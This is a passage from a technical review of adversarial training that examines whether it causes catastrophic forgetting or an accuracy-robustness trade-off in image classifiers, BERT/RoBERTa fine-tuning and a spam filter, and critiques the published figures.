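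The version of PGD they used may have contributed. It starts from the unaltered image, and its steps add up to exactly the perturbation budget, so a pixel moved one step in the wrong direction can no longer reach the limit of the allowed change. Mądry and colleagues used a random start and larger steps, so a pixel could still reach the limit after a wrong step.

Cai and colleagues finally added quantisation to the lessons and batch mixing. Quantisation rounds each pixel value to one of 16 levels before the network classifies the image. Accuracy under the wider set of attacks rose to between 65.93% and 75.66%. They acknowledged that other researchers had easily broken quantisation when it was the only defence.

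They considered standard accuracy separately and did not describe its decline as forgetting. With the ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the full method reached 88.49%, compared with 94.31% after ordinary training. On SVHN the difference was less than half a percentage point. They attributed the fairly small size of these losses to the unaltered images in the lessons and mixed batches.

### Robustness to earlier types of attack

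Zhou and Hua (2024), in *Defense without Forgetting*, considered a defender who meets new attacks over time and has to adapt the same network to each one. Privacy rules may prevent the defender from keeping the earlier data, and retraining on every attack whenever a new one appears would take more and more computation. The network therefore trains on one attack, then on the next without revisiting the first. This closely follows the original experiments on catastrophic forgetting, except that the tasks are attacks.

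The researchers compared training in sequence with joint training, in which the network trains on both attacks together. The table gives accuracies after the whole sequence.

| Dataset | Sequence | Accuracy under the first attack | Accuracy under the second attack | Accuracy under the first attack, joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | FGSM, then PGD | 96.48% | 94.71% | 96.72% |
| MNIST | PGD, then FGSM | 2.56% | 96.96% | 94.29% |
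| CIFAR-10 | FGSM, then PGD | 34.90% | 35.21% | 49.81% |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD, then FGSM | 17.14% | 60.24% | 42.56% |
| CIFAR-100 | FGSM, then PGD | 24.08% | 19.03% | 35.27% |
| CIFAR-100 | PGD, then FGSM | 20.89% | 30.47% | 21.45% |

Zhou and Hua conclude that forgetting is worse when the harder attack comes first. The order makes a very large difference on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, the gap to joint training is also larger when PGD comes first, but the figure of 34.90% is doubtful because the same number appears in their results for FGSM followed by ordinary images, and accuracy under FGSM should not normally be lower than under PGD. The CIFAR-100 results contradict the conclusion, since the network that trained on PGD first finished within one point of joint training, while the one that trained on FGSM first finished 11 points below it.

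They suggest that FGSM is so easy to learn that a network overfits to it. The results of training on PGD and then FGSM resemble catastrophic overfitting on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under FGSM was about ten points higher than after joint training, while accuracy under PGD was 25 points lower. PGD training had made the network robust, but the network then underwent ordinary FGSM training, during which a robust network can collapse.

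Zhou and Hua give accuracies only at the end of each task, so one cannot tell from their results whether robustness fell suddenly. Repeating the sequence with N-FGSM instead of FGSM would help separate the explanations. Like FGSM, N-FGSM trains without PGD examples, but it is much less prone to collapse. If the network kept its robustness to PGD, the absence of PGD examples could not have been the main cause.

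Sequences that end with unaltered images give clearer evidence of forgetting, because the network cannot overfit to a weak attack when the second task contains no attack. After PGD training followed by training on unaltered images, accuracy under PGD was 3.72% on MNIST and 15.19% on CIFAR-10, compared with 95.44% and 44.86% after joint training on the same two tasks. This is catastrophic forgetting in nearly its original sense, except that the network lost robustness and finished with high standard accuracy (98.59% on MNIST and 83.59% on CIFAR-10). CIFAR-100 was again an exception, with 20.21% accuracy under PGD compared with 22.54% after joint training.

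In the reverse sequence, ordinary training comes first, and forgetting means losing standard accuracy. Zhou and Hua suggest that this forgetting resembles the accuracy-robustness trade-off, the gap in standard accuracy between a robustly trained network and an ordinarily trained one. They argue that too much focus on the min-max objective makes a network forget the easier, unaltered images.

Joint training is a way to check this, because it keeps the unaltered images throughout. On CIFAR-10, standard accuracy was 71.09% with ordinary training followed by PGD training, and 72.58% with joint training. The gain was only about 1.5 points, so leaving out the unaltered images explains little of the low standard accuracy. With FGSM in place of PGD, the figures were 70.60% and 86.10%, so forgetting could explain much more of it. On CIFAR-100, joint training was ahead by about 5 points with PGD and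 14 with FGSM. Forgetting and the trade-off may both contribute, in proportions that depend on the attack and the dataset.

Zhou and Hua's remedy, AIR, uses no data from earlier attacks. It creates extra inputs by adding noise to the current attacked images or blending pairs of them, then penalises the network if its outputs differ from those of a copy saved before the new attack. After training on CIFAR-10 with PGD and then FGSM, the network with AIR had 43.00% accuracy under PGD, compared with 17.14% without AIR, and 52.26% under FGSM. Zhou and Hua acknowledge that AIR may impose a stronger smoothness constraint on the network. Smoothness also helps prevent catastrophic overfitting, so AIR's success does not establish whether it corrected forgetting or overfitting.

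They also trained a network on PGD with a strong budget and then with a weak one. Accuracy under the strong attack was 10.89%, compared with 36.57% after joint training. The result is hard to interpret because they give the strong budget as 8/255 and the weak one as 80/255. They may have reversed the two, but joint training gave almost the same accuracy at both budgets, which would be very surprising if the budgets differed tenfold.

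### Earlier adversarial examples

In the experiments described so far, the researchers deliberately changed the attack. *Exploring The Forgetting in Adversarial Training*, by Xianglu Wang and Hu Ding (2025), argues that forgetting also occurs when the attack stays the same. Because the weights keep changing, PGD gives the same photograph a different perturbation in each epoch, and training does not return to the old ones. Wang and Ding compare each stage of training to a new task in a sequence.

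They illustrate the idea with one attacked image of a ship, created early in training and then kept unchanged. The network classified it correctly in the first three of five stages and gave "ship" a probability of 41.79% in stage 2. By stage 5 the probability had fallen to 7.15%, and the network chose another class.

To measure the effect more widely, Wang and Ding collected the adversarial examples that the network classified correctly in each of the five stages. They then tested the final network on all five collections. These are the results when the change to each pixel value was limited. TinyImageNet is a subset of ImageNet.

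| Dataset | Stage 1 examples | Stage 2 examples | Stage 3 examples | Stage 4 examples | Stage 5 examples | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.36% | 91.43% | 89.21% | 90.65% | 90.21% | 89.97% |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.74% | 87.87% | 88.33% | 89.25% | 89.35% | 86.51% |
| SVHN | 88.61% | 92.52% | 92.45% | 92.91% | 90.18% | 91.33% |
| TinyImageNet | 58.98% | 81.53% | 80.70% | 81.05% | 75.83% | 75.62% |

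Wang and Ding describe the drop from 100% to these averages as forgetting. But every collection starts at 100% because they admitted only correctly classified examples, so its accuracy can only stay the same or fall. Suppose a network classifies 500 of 1,000 attacked images correctly, and those 500 are stored. Later it gets 50 of the stored images wrong but gets 50 of the others right. Its accuracy is still 50% on all 1,000 images but has fallen from 100% to 90% on the stored collection. Ordinary fluctuation near the boundaries between classes could produce much of the reported drop.

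No later stage could have made the network forget the stage 5 collection, so the loss on that collection gives a rough idea of the size of this effect. On CIFAR-10, the loss was almost 10%. The stage 1 collection lost only 1.85 percentage points more, so the CIFAR-10 results contain little evidence that later stages caused forgetting. The difference on SVHN was similar, at 1.57 points.

Wang and Ding also report a forgetting score that should exclude the last stage:

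$$FF = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\left(\max_{k<T} a_{k,j} - a_{T,j}\right)$$

Here T is the number of stages, and a with subscripts k and j is the accuracy on the stage j collection after stage k. Nearly all the published scores equal 100 minus the average in the table, so they do include the last stage. On CIFAR-100, the published score is 13.49, whereas the definition gives about 14.20. The difference is small, and neither version subtracts the loss that would occur without any later stage.

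The stage 1 results on the datasets with more classes are better evidence. The stage 1 collection finished 11.61 points below the stage 5 collection on CIFAR-100 and 16.85 points below it on TinyImageNet. When Wang and Ding limited the straight-line length of the perturbation instead, the differences were 11.28 and 17.55 points. Fluctuation like that in stage 5 would not easily explain gaps this large.

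On CIFAR-100, the final network's accuracy on the examples from stages 2 to 4 was within 1.5 points of its accuracy on the stage 5 examples, and on TinyImageNet it was higher. The loss is therefore concentrated in what the network learned at the beginning, rather than growing steadily with age. Early in training, a network may classify some images correctly using crude rules, such as ones based on overall colour, and then lose some of those correct answers when it replaces the rules with better ones. Retesting each collection a few epochs after creating it would show how much accuracy is lost before the next stage begins.

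Accuracy on a stored collection also differs from robust accuracy. The stored perturbations targeted an earlier version of the network, while an attacker would compute new ones from the final weights, and these would usually cause more errors. A network could therefore classify all the stored examples correctly and still be easy to attack, or misclassify some of them while becoming more robust overall.

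Wang and Ding's second experiment is closer to the original meaning of forgetting. They saved all the adversarial examples from the last epoch of each stage, then trained a fresh network on the saved sets one after another, without revisiting earlier sets. On CIFAR-10, the network's accuracy on the first set fell from 93.30% to 42.24% by the end of the sequence.

A loss of 51 points is much larger than any in the five-stage test, where the final network still classified 88.36% of its stage 1 examples correctly. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the stage 1 collection contained only examples the network had once classified correctly. Still, since every set contains the same underlying photographs, the loss shows that differences between the perturbations alone can cause severe forgetting. But the experiment also exaggerates how separate the stages are. The fresh network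 trained on each fixed set until its performance stopped improving, whereas in normal adversarial training the examples change a little with every update, so the network never fits one fixed set so completely.

A network can forget earlier adversarial examples without losing standard accuracy. Wang and Ding's TRADES run on CIFAR-10 lost 3.28 points of accuracy under 20-step PGD between its most robust checkpoint and the end of training, while standard accuracy rose from 83.25% to 84.36%. Their runs on CIFAR-100 and SVHN showed the same pattern, which is typical of robust overfitting. They conjecture that forgetting partly causes robust overfitting, and their remedy keeps the network's outputs close to those of its earlier checkpoints.

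### Earlier minibatches

In *Adversarial Training for Free!*, Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) warned that their method might cause a network to forget earlier minibatches. A minibatch is the small group of images used for one update of the weights. The method, which Wong and colleagues later compared with FGSM training, saves time by computing the gradients for the weights and the pixels together. It uses the weight gradients to update the network and the pixel gradients to update the perturbation.

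Each computation allows only one attack step, so the method trains on the same minibatch m times in a row. It divides the number of epochs by m to keep the total number of updates constant. With m = 8, a run planned for 200 epochs passes through the data only 25 times, and each image returns only after eight times as many updates.

Shafahi and colleagues described a hypothetical extreme case in which the first few minibatches contain all the informative images of one class. The network would then see nothing useful about that class for most of the epoch and might forget it.

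To measure how much repetition reduces accuracy, they trained networks on unaltered CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images with different values of m. Standard accuracy changed little for small m but fell sharply for large m. With m = 16, it was still above the 87.25% (CIFAR-10) and 59.87% (CIFAR-100) that seven-step PGD training achieved. They considered the loss acceptable because their method worked well with m no larger than 10.

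This experiment uses no adversarial examples. It also does not isolate forgetting even in ordinary training, because repeating a minibatch could also reduce accuracy by making the network fit that batch too closely. A direct test would measure accuracy on the first minibatches of an epoch right after training on them and again at the end of the epoch.

In the adversarial runs on CIFAR-10, standard accuracy fell as m increased:

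| Repeats of each minibatch (m) | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91.45% | 33.92% |
| 4 | 87.83% | 41.15% |
| 8 | 85.96% | 46.82% |
| 10 | 83.94% | 46.31% |

Forgetting is only one possible explanation for this decline. Increasing m also gives the attack more steps on each image, which makes the training examples stronger. In the experiment without attacks, accuracy at m = 16 was above 87.25%, and it was probably at least as high at m = 10. So repetition alone probably doesn't explain why adversarial training with m = 10 reached only 83.94%.

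### Standard accuracy and pretrained knowledge

Other researchers use the term when they train an existing model on adversarial examples and check whether it still performs well on ordinary inputs. *Introducing Adaptive Continuous Adversarial Training (ACAT) to Enhance ML Robustness* (2024) tests a spam filter for catastrophic forgetting by measuring its accuracy on the unaltered messages. *AMUN* (2025), a paper on making models forget selected training data, uses the term in the same way for an image classifier's loss of accuracy on ordinary test images. However, it labels its adversarial examples with the model's incorrect predictions, so its procedure is not adversarial training in the usual sense.

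For language models, the earlier task is often pretraining, where the model learns general patterns from a large collection of text. *How Should Pre-Trained Language Models Be Fine-Tuned Towards Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) uses "forgetting" to mean losing the linguistic features learned in pretraining. It argues that adversarial training worsens this loss because adversarial examples lie outside the usual range of the pretraining text and because training takes longer. It also argues that losing these features can hurt robustness as well as standard accuracy, because many of them help the model resist attacks.

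Forgetting can also be deliberate. To improve robustness on new images, *The Effectiveness of Random Forgetting for Robust Generalization* periodically resets a random selection of weights in the later layers during adversarial training, then lets the network relearn them with guidance from a more stable copy of itself.

It is unclear who first used "catastrophic forgetting" to mean a loss of standard accuracy in adversarial training. In an early connection between the two, Shafahi and colleagues warned in 2019 that repeating minibatches could cause catastrophic forgetting, but they tested this risk without attacks.

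## Does longer adversarial training from scratch lower standard accuracy?

Longer adversarial training from scratch usually does not lower standard accuracy. Training from scratch starts from random weights and uses adversarial examples from the beginning. Networks trained this way are less accurate on ordinary images than ordinarily trained networks, sometimes by more than 20 percentage points. In most runs, this gap is not due to forgetting, because the networks never reached the higher accuracy.

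### Never learning and forgetting

Let a(t) be the standard accuracy of a network after t epochs of adversarial training, T the last epoch, and a₀ the standard accuracy of a similar network after ordinary training. Then two quantities matter:

$$\text{trade-off gap} = a_0 - a(T), \qquad \text{loss over time} = \max_{t\le T} a(t) - a(T)$$

Suppose a normally trained network has a standard accuracy a₀ of 95%, and an adversarially trained network's standard accuracy rises to 70% by epoch 50 and 87% by epoch 200. The trade-off gap is 8 points, and the adversarially trained network has lost no accuracy over time. If it had instead reached 92% and then fallen to 87%, the gap would be the same, but the network would have lost 5 points to forgetting. Testing only the finished networks would give 95% and 87% in both cases, so it can't show whether forgetting occurred.

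Within a single run, standard accuracy usually falls little or not at all as training continues. In eight of the twelve runs that Rice and colleagues reported, it was higher at the end of training than at the most robust checkpoint. But average accuracy can hide losses on some images when others improve. In Xu and colleagues' CIFAR-100 run, the network got slightly worse at typical images late in training while it got much better at atypical ones.

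The min-max objective also gives a reason to expect improvement on the training images. The worst-case loss is never below the loss on the unaltered image, so reducing the worst-case loss lowers an upper bound on the unaltered image's loss. This argument applies only to images in the training set.

The results in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) fit this argument. Their PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network classified 99.84% of the unaltered training images correctly but only 83.51% of the test images. An ordinary network scored 100% and 93.81%. The PGD-trained network was therefore about ten points less accurate on new images but almost as accurate on the training images. McCloskey and Cohen's network, by contrast, failed on sums it had already learned.

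### A theorem on the trade-off

If adversarially trained networks never reach high standard accuracy, something must hold them back. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved that for some data no classifier can score highly on both measures. In their data model, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input consists of d + 1 numbers, called features:

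$$x_1 = \begin{cases} y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad\quad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y,\, 1)$$

Each of these features is drawn independently from 𝒩(ηy, 1), a bell curve with mean ηy and variance 1. The number η is small, for example 3/√d. With d = 10,000, η is 0.03, so any one of the weak features has the same sign as the label only about 51% of the time. Their average has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label about 99.9% of the time. If p is 0.95, the first feature alone matches the label 95% of the time.

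An attacker who can change every feature by up to ε = 2η, or 0.06, hardly affects the first feature, which is always 1 or −1, but can move the mean of every weak feature from ηy to −ηy. The average of the weak features then has the wrong sign about 99.9% of the time. A classifier that relies on this average therefore has almost perfect standard accuracy and almost no robust accuracy.

Tsipras and colleagues' theorem extends this to every possible classifier. If standard accuracy is at least 1 − δ, and the attacker's budget is at least 2η, then

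$$\text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

To see where the ratio comes from, take an input with the label +1 whose first feature is correct. The attack makes its weak features look like those of a −1 input but leaves its first feature at +1. The result is indistinguishable from an unaltered −1 input whose first feature is wrong. A classifier must give both the same label, so it can classify the attacked input correctly only by misclassifying the unaltered one. With p = 0.95, there are 19 attacked inputs of this kind for every such unaltered input. Lowering standard accuracy by one point can therefore raise robust accuracy by at most 19 points.

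For p = 0.95 and δ = 0.01, the bound is 0.95/0.05 × 0.01 = 0.19, so a classifier with 99% standard accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy.

| Standard accuracy | Highest possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 99% | 19% |
| 98% | 38% |
| 97% | 57% |
| 96% | 76% |
| 95% | 95% |

A classifier that uses only the first feature achieves the last row.

The bound holds for any amount of training data and does not depend on training time. A network that never uses the weak features has the full drop in standard accuracy without forgetting anything. A network could also learn the weak features and later drop them, which would be forgetting, but the theorem does not require this.

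Tsipras and colleagues also found that standard accuracy on real images declined as the attack grew stronger, even when the training batches included unperturbed images. Continuing to train on the old data is the usual way to prevent catastrophic forgetting, so the decline probably has another cause.

### Two kinds of error

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, accepted that the trade-off exists and looked for a way to manage it. They split the robust error, which is the share of inputs that a classifier gets wrong under the worst permitted attack, into two parts:

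$$R_{\text{rob}} = R_{\text{nat}} + R_{\text{bdy}}$$

The natural error, R_nat, is the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong without any attack. The boundary error, R_bdy, is the share that it gets right but that lie close enough to a boundary between classes for an attack to push them across.

*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) collects accuracy figures from which we can estimate both parts for CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 8/255 and a 20-step attack. A stronger attack could reveal more boundary error.

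| Training method | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.8% | 94.4% | 99.2% |
| PGD | 12.7% | 41.5% | 54.2% |
| TRADES | 16.0% | 28.6% | 44.6% |

PGD training raises natural error by about 8 points and lowers boundary error by about 53 points. TRADES, the method Zhang and colleagues derived from their analysis, raises natural error more and lowers boundary error more.

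The equation does not force a trade-off, since both errors could be zero. Zhang and colleagues gave an example in which they cannot both be zero. Inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the correct label switches every ε. A classifier that labels every input correctly has no natural error, but an attacker can push any input into a neighbouring interval with the opposite label, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always predicts "positive" gets half the inputs wrong, with or without an attack.

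TRADES lets the researcher choose between these extremes. For two classes, labelled Y = +1 and Y = −1, it minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\phi\big(f(X)\,Y\big) + \max_{X'} \phi\big(f(X)\,f(X')/\lambda\big)\right]$$

Here f is a score whose sign gives the predicted class, X′ is an attacked version of X, and φ is a loss that is large when its argument is negative. The left-hand term penalises wrong answers on ordinary inputs, and the right-hand term penalises answers that an attack can change. Increasing λ favours standard accuracy over robustness. In the example with alternating labels, a very large λ leads to the classifier that follows every switch in label, and a very small λ leads to the one that always predicts "positive".

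*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* describes a similar control, a margin parameter. In its CIFAR-10 experiments, raising this parameter from 0.1 to 1.1 lowered standard accuracy and increased robust accuracy. Values up to 0.2 barely reduced standard accuracy but gave much less robustness than larger values did. The standard accuracy of a robust network therefore depends partly on a setting chosen before training.

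### The separation between image classes

In both theoretical examples, the classes overlap or touch. Yang and colleagues tested whether this is true of real images. For each image, they found the nearest image from a different class, measuring distance as the largest difference in any pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1. An attacker can move each image by ε, so two classes need to be at least 2ε apart.

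| Dataset | Budget ε | Distance needed | Smallest distance between training images | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

Restricted ImageNet contains images from a subset of the ImageNet classes. For this dataset and SVHN, the researchers left out a few duplicates with conflicting labels and some very noisy images.

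Yang and colleagues then proved that classes separated in this way allow a perfect classifier, which assigns each input to the class with the nearest possible member. Suppose every cat image is at least 2r from every dog image. After a perturbation smaller than r, a cat image is still less than r from the nearest cat image and more than r from every dog image, so the classifier still labels it a cat. They concluded that the trade-off is not intrinsic to image classification, and pointed out that the data in Tsipras and colleagues' theorem lack this separation because the bell curves overlap.

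The proof shows that such a classifier exists, but not how to find it. The classifier would need access to every possible member of each class, while the CIFAR-10 training set has 50,000 images. The distance measure also counts two photographs as far apart if a single pixel differs enough, so a test image of a dog can be far from every cat in the training set without being close to any of the dogs. Tsipras and colleagues had argued that even if a perfect robust classifier exists, current networks might still depend on fragile features for their accuracy, and robust training would take those features away.

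These positions are compatible if the trade-off comes from the training methods rather than the images. Yang and colleagues therefore tried dropout, a standard remedy for overfitting that switches off random parts of the network during training. On SVHN, dropout raised the standard accuracy of TRADES from 91.85% to 94.10%, within three points of an ordinary network with dropout. Accuracy under PGD also rose, from 54.37% to 62.41%. On CIFAR-10, a harder dataset, dropout raised the standard accuracy of PGD training only from 83.51% to 85.20%, almost nine points below an ordinary network. Better generalisation can close part of the gap, but dropout alone did not close it on CIFAR-10.

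### Too few training images

Raghunathan and colleagues attributed the gap to limited training data. They showed that adding correct examples to a training set can make a model worse, even when a perfect model exists.

A small version of their example has three input numbers and a true rule that multiplies them by (1, 0, 1) and adds the results. The training data starts with one input, (0, 0, 1), and its correct answer, 1. Many rules fit this, so the learner uses the one with the smallest coefficients, which is (0, 0, 1). Adding the input (1, 1, 0), also with its correct answer, 1, changes the smallest rule that fits to (0.5, 0.5, 1). The first coefficient is now closer to its true value of 1, but the second, which had been correct by chance, has moved from 0 to 0.5.

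Whether this matters depends on the test inputs. Suppose the first and second numbers vary independently around zero, with average squares of 1 and 10. The extra example then raises the average squared error from 1 to 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 10 = 2.75. One more suitable example, such as (1, 0, 0), would determine all three coefficients and bring the error to zero. Adversarial examples are also extra data with correct labels. They give a network more information about inputs close to each training image, but fitting them can make its predictions worse elsewhere.

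On this account, the gap should shrink as the training set grows, as Raghunathan and colleagues observed on CIFAR-10. Tsipras and colleagues saw nearly the opposite, most clearly on MNIST, where adversarial training improved standard accuracy when there were few training images and lowered it when there were many. Raghunathan and colleagues cite theoretical work by Min and colleagues in which, for a weak attacker, the gap first grows with the amount of data and then shrinks. The two experiments may differ because they covered different parts of such a curve.

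Robust self-training reduced the loss of standard accuracy from adversarial training but did not eliminate it. The method trains an ordinary network, uses it to label 500,000 extra images, and then runs adversarial training on the original and extra images together. With PGD, this raised standard accuracy from 87.3% to 91.8% and robust accuracy from 45.8% to 58.5%. The extra images also raised the ordinary network's standard accuracy, from 95.2% to 96.4%, so the gap between ordinary and adversarial training shrank from 7.9 points to 4.6.

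The trade-off also depends on the type of attack. When the attack rotated and shifted images instead of changing pixel values, adversarial training gave 95.0% standard accuracy, compared with 94.6% for ordinary training.

### Attack strength is not training time

In *How benign is benign overfitting?*, Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020) trained ResNet-50 networks with different ℓ2 budgets, which limit the straight-line length of the perturbation. A budget of 0 means ordinary training. Both columns give accuracy on unaltered images.

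| ℓ2 budget | Test images | Training images |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.25% | 99.98% |
| 0.25 | 92.77% | 97.23% |
| 1.0 | 81.62% | 86.03% |

Each row is a separate network trained against an attack of a different strength, so this steady decline doesn't show that a network gets worse as adversarial training goes on. To measure the effect of duration, one would have to fix the attack strength and test the same network at successive checkpoints.

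Accuracy fell by about 14 points on both the training and test images. Sanyal and colleagues attribute this to images that the robust networks fail to learn because they are rare examples of their class or have wrong labels. An ordinary network memorises such images. Memorising a rare type of cat helps it classify a similar cat in the test set, and the researchers found pairs of similar training and test images in which the robust network misclassified both. The training images that only the robust network misclassified also scored higher than average on a measure of how much a network must memorise an image to classify it.

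They also gave random labels to 15% of the MNIST images. An ordinary network fitted every label, while an adversarially trained one failed to fit 997, of which 994 were random. This shows that robust training resists bad labels only weakly. MNIST has 60,000 training images, so about 8,100 of the random labels must have been wrong, and the robust network still learned most of them.

The networks may well never have classified the unlearned images correctly. But Sanyal and colleagues tested only finished networks, so they could not rule out that a network learned some of these images and later forgot them. Xu and colleagues' checkpoints make this less likely, since accuracy on atypical test images rose late in training.

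The 86.03% on training images is harder to reconcile with the 99.84% that Yang and colleagues measured. The two studies used different kinds of budget and may have trained for different lengths of time. If a longer run lets the network fit the rare images too, more training would reduce the shortfall on training images rather than cause it.

### The gap in the best robust models

Papers on adversarial training rarely report how accurate an ordinary model would have been. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) provides this figure for 186 models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks robust models by their accuracy under the most damaging attack known for each. The table gives the average accuracy of the ten models in each category that are most accurate under AutoAttack, and how far they trail published results for ordinary models.

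| Dataset and budget | Standard accuracy | Points behind the best ordinary model | Points behind the median ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel value | 93.65% | 5.85 | 5.05 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 budget of 0.5 | 93.80% | 5.70 | 4.90 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per pixel value | 74.87% | 21.21 | 15.13 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per pixel value | 77.94% | 13.06 | 4.56 |

Robustness accounts for only part of this accuracy gap, since the best ordinary models also have different designs and some were trained on far more data. Bunzel tried to exclude models trained on extra data, but the best scores were the same with and without the filter, so it probably missed some.

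Comparing networks of the same design better isolates the effect of adversarial training, but only about half the models had an exact match. Among the robust models that did, old and new, the average gap was 7.92 points on CIFAR-10 with the per-pixel budget, 13.96 on CIFAR-100 and 8.52 on ImageNet.

Bunzel's comparison includes no models published after 2024, so it does not measure the gap for newer ones. In April 2026, the leading CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench was still a 2024 model, with 93.68% standard accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy. Another 2024 model had scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, but a stronger attack reduced this to 73.10%. The leading CIFAR-100 entry was from 2023 and had 75.22% standard accuracy and 42.67% robust accuracy. Researchers still regard the trade-off as unsolved, and *Robust Alignment* (2026) compares its method with nine others designed to reduce it. The survey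 by Zhao and colleagues lists the trade-off and catastrophic overfitting as separate problems.

The leading 2024 model for CIFAR-10 is more than six points more accurate on ordinary images than Mądry and colleagues' 2017 network, and almost 28 points more accurate on adversarial images, despite facing a harder test. It is a much larger network and trained on 300 million synthetic images as well as the original data. Both accuracies rose together, which suggests that limited data and network size caused much of the early gap. Raghunathan and colleagues' account would predict the effect of limited data.

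## Do already trained models forget when trained on adversarial examples?

Trained models usually lose some of their earlier ability during adversarial training. Measured losses range from less than two percentage points in a spam filter to around 80 points in a network that learns new classes in sequence. "Forgetting" describes these losses better than it describes what happens in training from scratch, because the model had the ability before the later training began.

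Researchers call this kind of further training fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning also causes forgetting, so forgetting after adversarial fine-tuning does not by itself show that the adversarial examples caused it. Testing this requires comparing the two kinds of fine-tuning from the same trained model.

### Pretrained language models

*How Should Pre-Trained Language Models Be Fine-Tuned Towards Adversarial Robustness?* studies BERT and RoBERTa, two language models pretrained on large collections of text. The researchers fine-tuned them on IMDB, where the model judges whether a film review is positive or negative, and on SNLI, where it judges how two sentences relate logically. The attacks replace words with others of similar meaning, and are limited by a list of permitted substitutions instead of a limit on pixel changes.

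The researchers attribute the extra forgetting in adversarial fine-tuning to unfamiliar inputs and longer training. In support, they measured how far the weights moved from their pretrained values. The distance grew throughout adversarial fine-tuning and was larger when the training loss emphasised robustness more. However, they call this distance an imperfect guide to how much the model's behaviour has changed.

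Its remedy, RIFT, therefore works on the features, the list of numbers that a model computes from a text before choosing an answer. Let T be the features from a frozen copy of the pretrained model, S the features from the model in training, and Y the correct label. RIFT aims to increase

$$I(S;\,Y,T) = I(S;Y) + I(S;T\mid Y)$$

The mutual information I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Increasing I(S;Y) makes the features useful for the task. Increasing I(S;T | Y) preserves information from pretraining beyond what the label reveals.

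Nobody can compute the second term exactly, so RIFT replaces it with a matching task. The model in training receives an attacked review, and the frozen model receives the original along with other reviews that have the same label. The loss is low when the attacked review's features match those of the original better than those of the other reviews. A model whose features encoded only "positive" or "negative" couldn't pick out the original, because all the reviews have the same label.

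The table gives standard accuracy after three kinds of fine-tuning, and accuracy under a word-substitution attack called Genetic for the two adversarial kinds.

| Model and task | Standard accuracy, ordinary | Standard accuracy, adversarial | Standard accuracy, RIFT | Under attack, adversarial | Under attack, RIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, IMDB | 93.1% | 74.6% | 78.3% | 74.8% | 77.2% |
| RoBERTa, IMDB | 94.9% | 80.1% | 84.2% | 70.3% | 73.5% |
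| BERT, SNLI | 89.2% | 79.4% | 80.5% | 75.7% | 77.5% |
| RoBERTa, SNLI | 91.3% | 87.1% | 87.9% | 82.6% | 83.5% |

The 74.6% figure for BERT on IMDB is doubtful because it is slightly below the same model's accuracy under attack, and the paper gives 78.1% for the same method elsewhere. If 78.1% is right, RIFT improved BERT's standard accuracy on IMDB by only 0.2 points.

The large gap between ordinary and adversarial fine-tuning is closer to the accuracy-robustness trade-off than to a direct measure of forgetting. Neither model had learned to classify film reviews before fine-tuning, so neither could forget how. The models may have forgotten general knowledge of language, but the evidence for that comes mainly from the effect of RIFT, which recovered 4.1 of the 14.8 points that RoBERTa lost on IMDB, 1.1 of the 9.8 that BERT lost on SNLI, and 0.8 of the 4.2 that RoBERTa lost on SNLI. If RIFT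 works by preventing forgetting, the forgetting it prevented accounts for about 11% to 28% of the gap.

One comparison supports the claim that adversarial examples make forgetting worse. Encouraging RoBERTa to keep its pretrained features improved accuracy on IMDB by 4.1 points in adversarial fine-tuning, but by only about 0.3 points in ordinary fine-tuning. However, ordinary fine-tuning already reached 94.9%, which left less room for improvement. RIFT also ties the features of attacked text to those of the original, which could improve robustness even if the model had forgotten nothing.

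Penalizing the distance between the weights and their pretrained values was less successful. It lowered standard accuracy on SNLI by about one point for both models. Staying closer to the starting weights apparently does not necessarily improve performance.

BERT and RoBERTa are much smaller than current chat models and are used for narrower tasks. Adversarial training could damage a chat model's general knowledge or make it refuse harmless requests, and accuracy on film reviews is weak evidence about whether either would happen.

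### A spam filter and elastic weight consolidation

*Introducing Adaptive Continuous Adversarial Training (ACAT) to Enhance ML Robustness* tests for forgetting more directly, by measuring accuracy on the same data before and after adversarial training. The researchers trained a spam filter on unaltered emails, then attacked it by replacing words with others of similar meaning. This reduced its accuracy on a test set of altered emails to 69.70%. They then retrained the filter three times on small sets of altered and unaltered emails.

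With plain fine-tuning, accuracy on the altered test emails rose to 96.36%. Accuracy on the original training emails fell from 99.55% to as low as 97.81%. The researchers compared this with elastic weight consolidation, or EWC, a remedy for catastrophic forgetting that James Kirkpatrick and colleagues published in 2017. EWC adds a penalty to the loss on the new data:

$$L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^{*})^2$$

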